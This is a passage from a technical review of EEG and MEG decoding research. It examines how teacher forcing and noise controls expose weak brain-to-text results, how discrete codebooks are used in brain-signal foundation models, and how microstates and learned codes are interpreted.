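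One of DeWave's examples shows the effect. The person read that Bush "attended the University of Texas at Austin", and the output included "the University of California at Austin", which does not exist. Given the correct words "attended the University of", BART guessed "California". The test procedure then replaced "California" with "Texas" before the next guess, so that each guess continued the correct sentence instead of the generated one. A language model given "University of Texas at" can guess "Austin" without any brain signal. In the supplement, however, Duan and colleagues treat the example as a sign that DeWave recognised part of the sentence from the brain waves.

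The DeWave paper discloses this practice in a footnote and several captions, and its limitations section explains that it makes the task easier by turning translation into a series of single-word predictions. The researchers kept it to compare DeWave fairly with EEG-to-Text. However, the abstract gives the scores without mentioning it, and someone using such a system to communicate could not supply the correct words in advance.

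Another table in the supplement suggests that the EEG made little or no difference to DeWave's output under these conditions. Duan and colleagues trained DeWave on one person's recordings from ZuCo's second release, along with data from the first, and tested it on all 18 people in the second release. Thirteen of the 18 had identical values for all seven scores, to two decimal places. A model trained on a different person's recordings also gave the same 13 people identical BLEU-1 scores. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that DeWave is stable across people, but a decoder that used the EEG would be expected to make at least slightly different mistakes for each person, because their EEG differs. If BART guessed each word from the correct words before it, everyone who read the same sentences would get the same score. The other five people's scores may differ only because some of their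 recordings were missing.

### Replacing the brain signal with noise

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by DeWave's first author, Duan, tested this kind of explanation on EEG-to-Text, not DeWave. It trained and tested the model in four combinations: EEG for both, random numbers for both, EEG for training and random numbers for testing, and the reverse. It repeated this with three language models (BART, PEGASUS and T5), with and without teacher forcing during the test. If a decoder has learned to read EEG, its score should drop when random numbers replace the EEG.

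The table gives BLEU-1 for models that had the same kind of input in training and testing.

| Language model | EEG, teacher forcing | Noise, teacher forcing | EEG, no teacher forcing | Noise, no teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.31 | 39.69 | 13.69 | 14.22 |
| PEGASUS | 38.18 | 39.17 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| T5 | 43.50 | 43.63 | 16.64 | 15.54 |

A model that had never received any EEG did as well as one trained on it. Training on EEG and testing on noise, or the reverse, made no real difference either. With teacher forcing, BART trained on EEG scored 39.34 when tested on noise. Teacher forcing accounted for most of the score in every case.

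Without teacher forcing, the outputs had little to do with what people had read. When one person read a lukewarm film review, the decoder produced a sentence about a man who entered the US House of Representatives in 1946. Many outputs began with "He was", a natural opening for a system trained partly on Wikipedia biographies. When Jo and colleagues supplied the correct words again, the decoder produced exactly the same output for that film review from EEG as from noise.

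The T5 results hint slightly at a real signal. Without teacher forcing, T5 trained on EEG had a BLEU score of 16.64 when tested on EEG and 15.42 when tested on noise, and the gap was similar on a second selection of reading tasks. However, on that second selection, T5 trained and tested on noise scored 16.26, only half a point below the 16.76 for EEG. Any contribution from the brain was too small for BLEU to show clearly.

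The test shows that these decoders made little use of EEG, but a better decoder might find information that they missed. The test also did not cover DeWave. *Scientific Reports* published a later version of the work, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis*, in December 2025. Its abstract reports that "many" models did as well or better on noise but names none of them, so it is unclear from the abstract whether the later version tested DeWave. The case against DeWave therefore rests on its similarity to EEG-to-Text, its use of teacher forcing and the identical scores for 13 readers.

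BART can write plausible sentences whatever the codes contain, so fluent output does not show that the codes carry the EEG signal. A better test is to replace the codes, or the signal behind them, and see whether the output gets worse.

Researchers working with electrodes on the brain's surface had used a control of this kind years earlier. In *Brain-to-text*, Herff, Heger and colleagues (2015) recorded seven epilepsy patients as they read texts aloud. Their system estimated which speech sound accompanied each short stretch of brain activity, then used a pronunciation dictionary and a simple language model to assemble the sounds into words. They built the language model from the same texts the patients read, so it could have produced convincing output without information from the brain recordings.

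To check for this, they also trained a version on mismatched data. They shifted the recordings by half their length but not the sound labels, which paired real brain activity with the wrong sounds. The dictionary and language model stayed the same. In the session they describe in most detail, the properly trained system made fewer word errors than the mismatched one at every dictionary size. With a ten-word dictionary, the properly trained system got 75% of the words right.

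The task was much easier than DeWave's. The electrodes picked up a far clearer signal, the patients were speaking aloud, and the dictionary always included the words they had spoken. Vibrations from the voice may also have reached the electrodes, and shifting the data would not rule that out. But the control showed that the output depended on the recording. DeWave's paper cites this study but does not use its control.

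Other papers describe similar checks. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* compares its model with one trained on signals shuffled in time. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing*, an earlier EEG study, describes text classifiers that received either EEG or random noise as an additional input.

### Decoding without the correct words

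Since the noise test, researchers have tried to build EEG decoders that work without teacher forcing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, attribute much of the earlier failure to the data. They argue that existing benchmarks neglected how unstable EEG is, which confused the debate over whether it contains decodable language. They recorded a new dataset, COFETT, with a 128-channel cap and report evidence that decoding without teacher forcing is feasible. If they are right, the noise test results partly reflect a weakness of ZuCo, and the same decoders might do better on other recordings. Showing that decoding is feasible does not, however, imply that the decoded text is accurate enough to use.

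Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, changed the decoder instead. Their system, SemKey, first estimates four properties of the sentence from EEG: its topic, whether its tone is neutral, its length and how predictable its words are. It puts these into a prompt for a language model, which must draw on the EEG vectors through its attention layers as it writes. They compared SemKey with EEG-to-Text and with GLIM, an earlier system that also works without teacher forcing. EEG-to-Text stood in for DeWave and another older model because it was the only one of the three whose code was fully available.

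Their results show how misleading BLEU can be. Without teacher forcing, EEG-to-Text produced the same sentence for every input. When they scored each output against the original sentence, EEG-to-Text still had the highest BLEU-1, at 11.90 compared with 8.98 for SemKey and 7.84 for GLIM, because the sentence it repeated was full of common words.

SemKey recovered 2.71% of the correct content words from EEG and 0.04% from noise, so its output depends on its input. EEG-to-Text recovered 2.04% in both cases. Even with EEG, SemKey still missed more than 97% of the content words.

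SemKey did better when the task was to pick the right sentence from a list. Its output was closer to the correct sentence than to any of 23 random alternatives 16.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Some of this could come from recognising the topic, which in ZuCo means telling movie reviews from Wikipedia sentences. If half the sentences came from each source, a decoder that identified only the topic, and always correctly, would pick the right sentence from two options 75% of the time and from 24 options about 8% of the time. SemKey scored 72.3% with two options, which recognising the topic could explain. Its score with 24 options is about twice what topic alone would give, though sentence length may explain part of the difference.

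A decoder may be able to identify a sentence's topic without using brain activity that reflects understanding of the sentence. People read the movie reviews and the Wikipedia sentences in separate tasks, and all the reviews belong to ZuCo's first release. SemKey's encoder also receives labels for the reader and the dataset, which would rule out a movie review for anyone in the second release. Passing a noise test shows that a decoder uses something in the recording, but that could be a trace of the person or the task.

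*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that EEG may preserve a few key ideas from a sentence even if it cannot specify every word. Its system compares the EEG for each word with a fixed list of 100 keywords and picks the closest match. This is much like a vector quantiser whose codes are readable from the start, because each code is the vector of a known word. The system keeps the five keywords it is most confident about, in reading order. The language model Llama 2 then writes a sentence from them, with the help of five similar sentences retrieved from ZuCo.

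Yang and colleagues scored the output by ranking all 300 to 407 sentences in the reading task by their similarity to it. The correct sentence was in the top five 67.6% of the time, compared with less than 2% for guessing. The rate was 51.2% with three keywords, 62.3% with seven, and 28.4% for a system that decoded the full sentence directly. It was 31.7% for people whose recordings were not in the training data.

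Their main control tests the keywords, the stage where DeWave most needed a test. They replaced the decoded keywords with random ones, or with correct ones taken from the sentence, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Random keywords made retrieval much worse, and decoded keywords scored closer to correct keywords than to random ones. The intermediate keywords therefore do affect the result in this system.

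Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the task remains far from open translation. Five choices from 100 keywords can carry about 33 bits of information, while identifying one of 407 sentences takes fewer than 9, so many of the keywords could be wrong and the system could still pick the right sentence. The retrieval step also searches the full list of sentences for the task, so it can give the language model the correct sentence. Accuracy was also sensitive to the size of the keyword list, at 40.9% with 50 keywords and 31.8% with 200.

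These results are hard to reconcile with Zhou and Liu's analysis, which uses the same kind of word-level features from ZuCo. Those features scored 0.53 at telling content words from function words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four simple eye-tracking measures, such as how long the reader looked at the word, scored 0.64. The EEG score rose to 0.80 when Zhou and Liu averaged over 64 words of the same class, so the signal exists but is very faint in any single word. Recovering specific keywords should be harder than separating two broad classes. The closed list of sentences may explain much of the discrepancy, but an independent repeat of the Brain-CLIPLM experiment would help.

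Zhou and Liu's decoder, EEGHyena2, uses EEG to rank the words in its lexicon and to estimate each word's part of speech. Llama 2 then scores the most likely candidates in context. Every system in their comparison receives the start of the sentence, up to the first word the reader looked at. One competitor is Llama 2 alone, which gets that opening and a target length but no EEG.

EEGHyena2 scored 21.4 on BLEU-1, and Llama 2 without EEG scored 20.8. After the given opening, Llama 2 without EEG recovered 1.9% of the correct content words, compared with 1.4% for EEGHyena2. NeuroLM, a brain-signal foundation model, recovered the most of all the methods, at 2.6%.

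Even word accuracy, which measures how often the right word is in the right place, can mislead. Versions of EEGHyena2 correctly produced 7.8% to 9.5% of the words the reader had looked at, but this includes the word given at the start. Each recording has about 14 such words, so that word alone accounts for roughly 7 percentage points. The version with the highest word accuracy had the lowest BLEU-1, 10.1, because its outputs were short. Adding common words to reach the expected length raised BLEU-1 to 21.4 but slightly lowered word accuracy.

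The EEG did have some influence on the output. On a second collection of reading data, ROAMM, Zhou and Liu replaced everything the decoder had inferred from a recording's EEG with averages from the training data, leaving the language model and the output length policy unchanged. A score for correct words in the correct order fell from 10.47% to 7.89%. The test covered 320 recordings but only 47 different sentences, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhou and Liu think the EEG probably affects the form of the output more than it helps recover the content words.

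## Discrete tokens in general-purpose models of brain signals

Unlike DeWave, which learned one task from one collection of recordings, a brain-signal foundation model learns general patterns, without labels, from many collections made for different purposes. Researchers then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller labelled dataset) for a particular job, such as detecting seizures or scoring sleep. Several of these models use a vector quantiser, and their developers report better results than earlier systems. But some use the quantiser only during training, and the finished model makes its decisions without codes.

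### LaBraM's two training stages

*Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (Jiang, Zhao and Lu, 2024) describes LaBraM, a model whose pattern many later designs follow. LaBraM cuts the signal from each electrode into one-second patches of 200 readings. It adds learned labels to each patch for its time and its electrode's position on the scalp, so it can accept recordings from caps with different numbers of electrodes. It processes up to 256 patches at once, such as four seconds from 64 electrodes.

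The first stage trains a tokeniser. An encoder turns each patch into a vector, and the quantiser picks the closest of 8,192 codes by cosine similarity. A decoder then uses the codes to predict the Fourier spectrum of each patch. The spectrum describes a waveform as a sum of sine waves, giving each wave's strength (amplitude) and the point in its cycle where it starts (phase). Jiang and colleagues had tried to reconstruct the raw waveform, but training did not converge. Training converged with the spectrum, although the decoder recovered phases less well than amplitudes.

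A choice of one code from 8,192 carries 13 bits, which is very little for 200 readings. The encoder contains a transformer, as in DeWave, so a patch's code can also reflect other patches.

In the second stage, Jiang and colleagues freeze the tokeniser and train a separate transformer. They hide half the patches, and for each hidden patch the transformer assigns a probability to each of the 8,192 codes. Training raises the probability of the code that the tokeniser chose. They then hide the other half instead and repeat the process, so one run of the tokeniser supplies the codes for two rounds of training.

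A model that predicts codes instead of the signal can represent several possible waveforms at once. Suppose the visible patches contain a steady rhythm of ten waves a second but don't reveal when each hidden wave peaks. A model trained to predict the signal with squared error does best by predicting the average of all the possible waveforms, which is a flat line. A model that predicts codes can divide its probability among those waveforms. Cho, Gohil and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models*, give this as one advantage of discrete tokens.

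Jiang and colleagues pretrained LaBraM on 2,535 hours of EEG from about 20 datasets. They built versions with 5.8 million, 46 million and 369 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Their two main tests use clinical recordings from Temple University Hospital. In one, the model classifies ten-second segments as normal or abnormal. In the other, it sorts five-second segments into six types, including eye movements and several patterns seen in epilepsy. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common class.

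On the abnormality test, the smallest LaBraM scored 81.4% and the best earlier model scored 79.7%. On the event-type test, the scores were 64.1% and 52.8%. The largest LaBraM scored 82.6% and 66.2% on the two tests, respectively. None of the test recordings appeared in pretraining, but about 73% of the pretraining hours came from the same hospital as the test recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how well LaBraM would do at other hospitals.

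Much of LaBraM's accuracy on the harder task, classifying event types, came from fine-tuning. Accuracy was 64.1% with fine-tuning, but 34.6% when Jiang and colleagues left the pretrained transformer unchanged and trained only a simple output layer.

### Codes as targets and codes as a bottleneck

LaBraM needs its tokeniser only for pretraining. The fine-tuned model takes in continuous patches, processes them in continuous layers, and passes the average of the results to a classifier. It therefore detects a seizure, for example, without using discrete codes at any step.

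Someone could still run the tokeniser on the same recording and save the codes, but this log would describe the recording without showing what the classifier used. Two recordings with identical codes could get different diagnoses, because the classifier receives details that the tokeniser discards.

PatchCode works in the same way. In *PATCHCODE*, a poster presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues state that codes are only targets and never enter the encoder. The tokeniser closely resembles LaBraM's, with one-second patches, 8,192 codes and a decoder that predicts amplitude and phase. The main network trains on three tasks. It predicts the code of each hidden patch, and it predicts the continuous vector that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the recording. The third task is to predict the network's own vector from the code. None of the codes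 are kept after training.

*BrainCodes* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) uses an existing tokeniser, BioCodec, and keeps it frozen throughout. BioCodec divides each electrode's signal into about 21 frames a second and passes every frame through six residual stages with 256 codes each. The sum of the six chosen code vectors, after a learned rescaling, is a vector of 128 numbers. A transformer receives these vectors and nothing else from the recording, in pretraining and after fine-tuning. During pretraining it also predicts the codes of hidden frames, so the codes serve as both input and target.

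Bao and colleagues put the quantiser even earlier in the pipeline. They train their system, ReBrain, on recordings from inside the skull and then freeze it. Its decoder turns the codes for scalp EEG back into a waveform, one electrode at a time. An ordinary seizure detector receives the rebuilt waveform instead of the original, and its design doesn't need to change because the input has the same shape.

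The transformer in BandVQ (Sukhbaatar, Imamura and Tanaka, 2026) takes the code numbers themselves as input and looks up a learned vector for each, much as a language model does with words. It also receives a rounded measure of the signal's power and labels for the type of task and the stage of the experiment, so its decisions depend on more than the codes.

When the codes are a true bottleneck, a log of them contains everything about the recording that could have affected the decision, unlike a log of LaBraM's codes. If two recordings from the same electrodes produce the same codes, BrainCodes must give them the same answer, and so must a detector placed behind ReBrain. The log doesn't show how the decision was made, because everything after the quantiser is continuous. BrainCodes has nine transformer layers between the quantiser and the vectors its classifier uses, or fewer if some of the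 nine belong to the later layers that rebuild the sequence, and none of them outputs codes.

### More codes for each second of signal

Using a single code for each second of signal loses much of the signal. In *NeuroRVQ*, Barmpas, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran LaBraM's tokeniser on a dataset that was not used to train it, then converted the output back into a waveform. With the original and reconstructed signals on the same scale, the mean squared error was 0.598, compared with 0.072 for their own tokeniser. These errors correspond to correlations of about 0.70 and 0.96 between the two signals.

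Part of the problem is limited capacity, which residual stages can increase without one very large codebook. In *BrainRVQ*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) use three stages of 8,192 codes each for the waveform and another three for its spectrum. They argue that the waveform is better for brief events such as epileptic spikes, while the spectrum is better for sustained rhythms. Each one-second patch gets six codes, or 78 bits.

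Another difficulty is that slow brain waves are usually much stronger than fast ones. If a slow rhythm has ten times the amplitude of a fast one, omitting the fast rhythm adds only a hundredth as much squared error as omitting the slow one. A small codebook trained to minimise that error will use nearly all its codes for the slow rhythm, even if the fast one matters more for the task.

BandVQ splits the signal into five frequency bands, from 0.5 to 45 Hz, and trains a separate codebook for each. Sukhbaatar and colleagues first scale every segment of signal to the same strength so that weak bands aren't at a disadvantage. This scaling removes information about power, so the transformer receives power as a separate input.

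NeuroRVQ passes each patch through four sets of filters, some suited to slow changes and some to fast ones, and gives each set its own residual quantiser with eight stages of 8,192 codes. One second of one electrode's signal becomes 32 codes, or 416 bits. Barmpas and colleagues also changed how the tokeniser learns phase. Phase is an angle, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, but ordinary squared error is calculated as if they were 358 degrees apart. NeuroRVQ avoids this by comparing the angles as directions on a circle.

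They also add a loss on the raw waveform, and BrainRVQ reconstructs the waveform directly. LaBraM's failure to converge on raw signals was therefore probably specific to its set-up.

The table shows how far the budgets have grown. The bits are upper limits for one second of signal from one electrode.

| Model | Codes per second | Bits per second | What the finished model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
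| LaBraM | 1 | 13 | Continuous patches |
| BrainRVQ | 6 | 78 | Continuous patches |
| NeuroRVQ | 32 | 416 | Continuous patches |
| BrainCodes | 125 | 1,000 | Sums of code vectors |

The last entry for NeuroRVQ is an interpretation. Barmpas and colleagues write that the model "operates on the tokenized representation", but the architecture they describe first applies filters to the patches and learns by predicting the codes of hidden patches. The codes are therefore training targets, as in LaBraM.

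BrainCodes uses the most bits of the four, and it needs them more because its codes are a bottleneck, so anything lost at the quantiser is unavailable to the rest of the model. When codes are only training targets, the finished model still has access to whatever they miss. The six choices in BrainCodes provide 48 bits per frame, or about four bits for each of the 250 readings a second.

The more codes a model produces, the harder they are for a person to use. A 64-electrode recording produces 64 codes a second in LaBraM, 2,048 in NeuroRVQ and 8,000 in BrainCodes. Most of the additional codes come from later residual stages, which depend on the earlier ones. BrainRVQ accounts for this dependence by training its transformer to predict the first code of a hidden patch, then the second given the correct first code, and so on. Mistakes on the first code count twice as much as those on the second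 and four times as much as those on the third.

### What the codes add to accuracy

The developers' best results are impressive for such small models. BrainCodes has 1.9 million trainable parameters, not counting its frozen tokeniser, and was pretrained on about 820 hours of EEG from 1,131 children and adolescents. Avramidis and colleagues compared it with REVE, which has 69 million parameters, uses no codebook, and was trained on recordings from more than 25,000 people. On seven standard datasets, BrainCodes covered an average of 60.9% of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy, compared with 58.1% for REVE and 50.1% for LaBraM. BrainCodes did best on five of the seven.

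BrainCodes did especially well with few electrodes. In a six-class sleep-scoring test with electrodes in the ear, it reached 52.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 41.8% for the best of the four competing models. It also led on imagined movements recorded with a four-electrode headband, at 58.9% compared with 50.8%.

Barmpas and colleagues fine-tuned NeuroRVQ and nine other foundation models on five kinds of task, then tested each model on people whose recordings had been left out of fine-tuning. NeuroRVQ did best on four of the five kinds. It also had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 74.9%, followed by REVE at 70.8%.

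However, the two other codebook models in that comparison did not do well. Among the eight models tested on all five tasks, LaBraM came sixth with an average of 68.6%, and BrainOmni, which uses residual codes, came seventh with 65.1%. Four models without codebooks beat both. If quantising were the main cause of NeuroRVQ's success, the other codebook models would probably have ranked higher.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the codes, because the models differ in many other ways. BrainCodes, for example, also has a new method for representing electrode positions and an additional training exercise. In that exercise, Avramidis and colleagues add artificial rhythmic bursts to the signals from some electrodes, and the model learns to identify each burst's frequency, duration and location.

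Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They kept LaBraM's transformer and changed only what it learned to predict. The table gives balanced accuracy after fine-tuning.

| What the model learned to predict | Six event types | Normal or abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 64.1% | 81.4% |
| The tokeniser's continuous vectors | 61.6% | 80.6% |
| Fourier spectrum, without a tokeniser | 57.3% | 81.7% |
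| Raw signal, without a tokeniser | 56.3% | 82.6% |

On classifying event types, codes as the target scored 6.8 points higher than the spectrum. Continuous vectors from the tokeniser account for 4.3 of those points, and making the target discrete adds the other 2.5. On the simpler task of spotting abnormal recordings, the raw signal was the best target. Jiang and colleagues suggest that codes help with tasks that depend on higher-level patterns, whereas abnormal segments are easy enough to recognise by eye that the signal itself is sufficient.

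Their explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The 2.5-point difference is about as large as the effect of some routine training choices. When they hid 40% of the patches and then the other 60%, instead of half each time, accuracy in classifying event types fell from 64.1% to 61.7%. Fine-tuning only the last eight of the twelve transformer layers raised it to 66.1%.

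PatchCode's results also suggest a small benefit. Yu and colleagues removed one training exercise at a time and measured accuracy on three datasets. Without code prediction, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on emotion recognition, 1.0 on imagined movement and 1.1 on sleep scoring. Removing the exercise in which the model predicts one continuous vector from another lowered it by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Two of the three exercises involve codes, so removing one at a time never tested a version without any codes. The poster also gives two very different scores for the full system on the same imagined-movement dataset, 58.4% and 83.5%, so its small differences are weak evidence.

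Barmpas and colleagues tested whether better codes lead to better performance. They trained two tokenisers with the same architecture but different losses. One had a reconstruction error of 0.946, and the other, which used the improved treatment of phase and amplitude, had an error of 0.035. They used each tokeniser to pretrain an otherwise identical model on one dataset of movements, then fine-tuned both models on another dataset of four kinds of movement. Accuracy was 58.5% with the higher-error tokeniser and 64.0% with the lower-error one.

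They then kept the improved loss and varied the number of residual stages.

| Tokeniser | Reconstruction error | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with the pretrained model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older loss, 8 stages | 0.946 | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| Improved loss, 1 stage | 0.35 | 62.7% | 59.0% |
| Improved loss, 2 stages | 0.12 | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| Improved loss, 8 stages | 0.035 | 64.0% | 58.9% |

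More than three-quarters of the gain came by the time the error had fallen to 0.35. Going from one stage to eight cut the error tenfold but added only 1.3 points, less than the typical variation between test groups. With the pretrained model frozen, the additional stages made no difference. Barmpas and colleagues conclude that once a tokeniser captures the structure relevant to the task, further detail brings diminishing returns.

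This is good evidence that a very poor tokeniser does harm, though it comes from a single task. It also suggests that designers who want readable codes could use far fewer of them without losing much accuracy, at least when the codes are only targets. Every model in the experiment learned from codes, so the results don't show that codes are better than continuous targets.

A separate experiment used the same pretraining data and training procedure for NeuroRVQ and LaBraM. NeuroRVQ averaged 74.9% across the five tasks and LaBraM 69.5%. Barmpas and colleagues attribute the higher score to the tokeniser, but NeuroRVQ's main model also differs from LaBraM's because it keeps the four sets of filters.

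### When the signal has to pass through the codes

Bao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on using codes as a bottleneck. They placed ReBrain in front of four seizure detectors and tested each on recordings from four hospitals. ReBrain improved results for all 16 combinations of detector and hospital, with an average gain of about 0.08 in F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of seizures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On the hardest dataset, F1 scores roughly doubled for three of the four detectors.

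They then trained an identical system on scalp EEG instead of recordings from inside the skull. When the detectors used this system's output, they did about as well as they did on the raw signal, and often slightly worse. The benefit therefore depended on which recordings the codes were learned from, and passing the signal through a codebook was not enough by itself.

Further controls support this reading. Bao and colleagues trained versions on two kinds of artificial noise, one of which had the same balance of frequencies as brain activity. Both versions made seizures harder to separate from background activity than they were in the raw signal. A version trained on recordings from inside dogs' skulls made them easier to separate, though less so than the version trained on human recordings. So the codes had captured something more specific than the balance of frequencies.

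Their measurements also show how the improvement came about. Across six standard descriptions of waveform shape, segments of the same kind became more alike, while the average distance between seizure and background segments hardly changed. The quantiser had removed variation irrelevant to seizures. Duan and colleagues had hoped DeWave's codebook would remove differences between readers in the same way.

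These results don't show that the codes have to be discrete, because the comparison with scalp EEG changed the training data but kept the quantiser. A continuous autoencoder trained on the same recordings from inside the skull might remove the same unwanted variation, since it too would have learned to reproduce only that kind of signal.

A bottleneck removes whatever its codes can't express, which may include useful information. ReBrain used recordings from epilepsy patients, and Bao and colleagues found no statistically significant gain on tasks for controlling a computer with brain signals.

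BrainCodes is similarly selective. Avramidis and colleagues added artificial signals to EEG and trained a simple classifier to identify them from each model's internal vectors. With the strongest signals, the classifier could tell four brain rhythms apart 95% of the time using BrainCodes, compared with 88% using REVE. But BrainCodes did worst of all the models at distinguishing noise with equal power at all frequencies from noise that weakens at higher frequencies, with at most 76% accuracy. CBraMod, which has no codebook, reached 99%.

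Avramidis and colleagues see this as a strength because the general slope of the spectrum is often less informative than the rhythms, but it would be a weakness in any task where the slope matters. The quantiser may not be the cause, since BrainCodes did well on a test that closely resembles the training exercise with artificial bursts.

### Fixed bins and well-tuned rivals

Even if discrete tokens are useful, it is unclear whether a model needs to learn them. Cho and colleagues at Oxford compared learned and fixed tokenisers on three public MEG datasets. Their tokenisers assign a token to each reading instead of summarising a longer patch. A fixed tokeniser sorts readings into preset ranges, which might each contain the same number of readings or be narrower near zero.

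The learned tokeniser is a small network that chooses a token for each moment. Every token has its own short waveform, and a decoder adds up these waveforms to rebuild the signal. The tokeniser picks the token with the highest score, whereas a standard vector quantiser searches for the nearest vector. Cho and colleagues describe it as a relative of the VQ-VAE whose codebook is in the decoder.

The researchers used the tokens from each tokeniser to pretrain MEG-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next token as a language model does, and kept its architecture the same. They checked how accurately it predicted tokens, whether the brain activity it generated looked realistic, and how well it performed on decoding tasks with and without fine-tuning. Fixed and learned tokenisers both reconstructed the signal accurately and did about equally well on most measures, but the learned tokeniser was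 consistently better for identifying individuals from their recordings.

Better identification is useful for studying how people's brains differ, but it could be a drawback in a decoder meant to work for everybody, which has to ignore those differences.

The Oxford result agrees with Mentzer and colleagues' finding that, for images, rounding to fixed levels worked nearly as well as a learned codebook. It doesn't show whether the same is true for LaBraM or BrainCodes. A token for one reading describes only a single number, so there is little for a codebook to learn. A one-second patch has far more structure, and Cho and colleagues leave tokenisers for such patches to future work.

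Some of the reported advantages may also arise because the rival models were poorly tuned. Jiang and colleagues took the scores of rival models from an earlier paper, and Avramidis and colleagues used published scores where the test procedures matched. A small model trained from scratch can be very sensitive to settings such as its learning rate, so poor settings can lower its score and exaggerate the newer model's advantage.

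Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, tried to correct for this. They tuned four EEG foundation models and five conventional models, then compared them on four datasets. They tuned the conventional models with an automated search that starts many combinations of settings and abandons the weak ones early. The foundation models have fewer settings to choose and need much more computation to run, so the search for them was smaller. In some cases the conventional models matched or beat the foundation models with far fewer parameters.

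Wang and colleagues tested foundation models pretrained on only the target dataset and, in a separate test, models with no pretraining. They conclude that pretraining is indispensable when labelled data are scarce. This supports the basic case for foundation models, but it doesn't show whether codes work better than other training targets.

Wang and colleagues also tested which features of EEG the fine-tuned models relied on, by altering the input and measuring how far accuracy fell. One alteration kept the strength of every frequency but scrambled the timing of the waves. Others disturbed the signal from one region of the scalp or removed one band of frequencies. The models generally depended on the features that neuroscientists would expect for each task. The researchers didn't need to read any codes to find this, because the method uses only the model's input and its answers.

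## What the codes learned from brain signals stand for

To learn what a code stands for, researchers have to compare when it appears with something already known about the recording, such as a neurologist's note of when a seizure began. Few have done this for learned codebooks. Researchers have far more experience with EEG microstates, a simpler vocabulary made by sorting maps of scalp voltage into a handful of recurring classes.

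### Microstates, a vocabulary of a few maps

Dietrich Lehmann and colleagues described microstates in 1987. At any moment, the voltages at all the electrodes form a map of the scalp. The analysis first measures how much the voltage varies across each map, a quantity called global field power:

GFP(t) = √( (1/N) Σ_i (V_i(t) − V̄(t))² )

N is the number of electrodes, V_i(t) is the voltage at electrode i, and V̄(t) is the average over all electrodes. Four electrodes that read 3, 1, −1 and −3 microvolts have a global field power of 2.24 microvolts. The researcher keeps the maps from the peaks of this measure, where the pattern is clearest, and groups them with a clustering algorithm such as k-means. The centre of each group becomes a template. A program then labels every moment of the recording with the template that correlates best with it. The result is a string such as AAAABBBCCA, in which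 a state usually lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The templates work as a codebook, and the labelling step is a nearest-code lookup. Correlation compares only the shapes of maps, so readings of 6, 2, −2 and −6 get the same label as the example above. Each label is one of six, so it carries at most 2.6 bits about the whole head, whereas LaBraM uses 13 bits for one second at a single electrode.

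*Brain-Token Learning* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on what microstates are linked to. Some studies trace microstate classes to different networks of brain regions. Others find that people with schizophrenia, depression or autism differ in how long states last, how often they occur or how they follow one another. Most of these links concern statistics of the whole sequence, so they don't define what any single class means.

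Researchers disagree about how many classes there are and whether the brain really jumps between discrete states. Clustering can't settle whether the states are discrete, because k-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests even if the maps change smoothly from one to another. The number of classes a study finds depends partly on how many electrodes it uses. One standard criterion, which Ye and colleagues use, penalises additional templates by multiplying the unexplained variance by ((N − 1)/(N − K − 1))², where N is the number of electrodes and K is the number of templates. Going from four templates to six raises this penalty by 36% with 19 electrodes but by only 7% with 63. Ye and colleagues chose six templates for two datasets with 63 electrodes and four for three others, one of which had 62 electrodes.

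Their system uses the labels as tokens. It merges consecutive repeats, so AAAABBBCCA becomes ABCA, and passes the sequence to a small transformer. Merging discards how long each state lasted, a property that earlier studies linked to psychiatric disorders. In a new dataset of 49 people watching emotional videos of about 11 minutes each, the system distinguished positive from negative ratings with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a standard transformer. The gains on other datasets were mostly smaller. According to the text, the system outperformed every rival on DEAP, but in the results table one rival scores 94.7% and the new system 66.7%. The rival's figure may be a misprint.

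Ye and colleagues ran a more useful test of what the tokens mean by swapping templates between datasets. If the templates capture states that all brains share, templates from one group of people should work for another. With templates from the other four datasets, accuracy on the video ratings fell from 88.3% to between 69.4% and 82.3%. Accuracy on a related task, judging whether the video itself was positive or negative, fell from 91.2% to between 66.2% and 73.3%. In a few clinical tests, templates from another dataset did better than the dataset's own. The largest gain, from 92.3% to 98.0% in detecting depression, amounts to about three of the 56 people tested. Ye and colleagues conclude that the patterns transfer substantially, but the drops on the video tasks suggest that much of the information in the tokens is specific to a dataset.

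A microstate's template is a scalp map, which is at least easy to picture. A learned code has no such picture, so researchers have to infer its meaning from when it appears.

### From "appears during seizures" to "means seizure"

In an invented example, a tokeniser divides recordings from 20 epilepsy patients into 100,000 one-second patches, 1,000 of them during seizures. Code 5 appears in 500 patches, 400 of them during seizures.

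Precision is the share of a code's appearances that coincide with the event, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Recall is the share of the event's patches that have the code, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Only 1% of all patches come from seizures, so code 5 is a strong warning sign. But its absence does little to rule out a seizure, because 60% of seizure patches have other codes.

Suppose code 6 appears in 900 of the seizure patches and in 8,100 others. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 10%. A figure highlighting code 6 in three seizures would look as convincing as one for code 5, even though nine out of ten appearances of code 6 are outside seizures.

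Even high precision can be misleading if one person supplies most of the data. The table splits the same invented counts for code 5 between one patient and the other 19.

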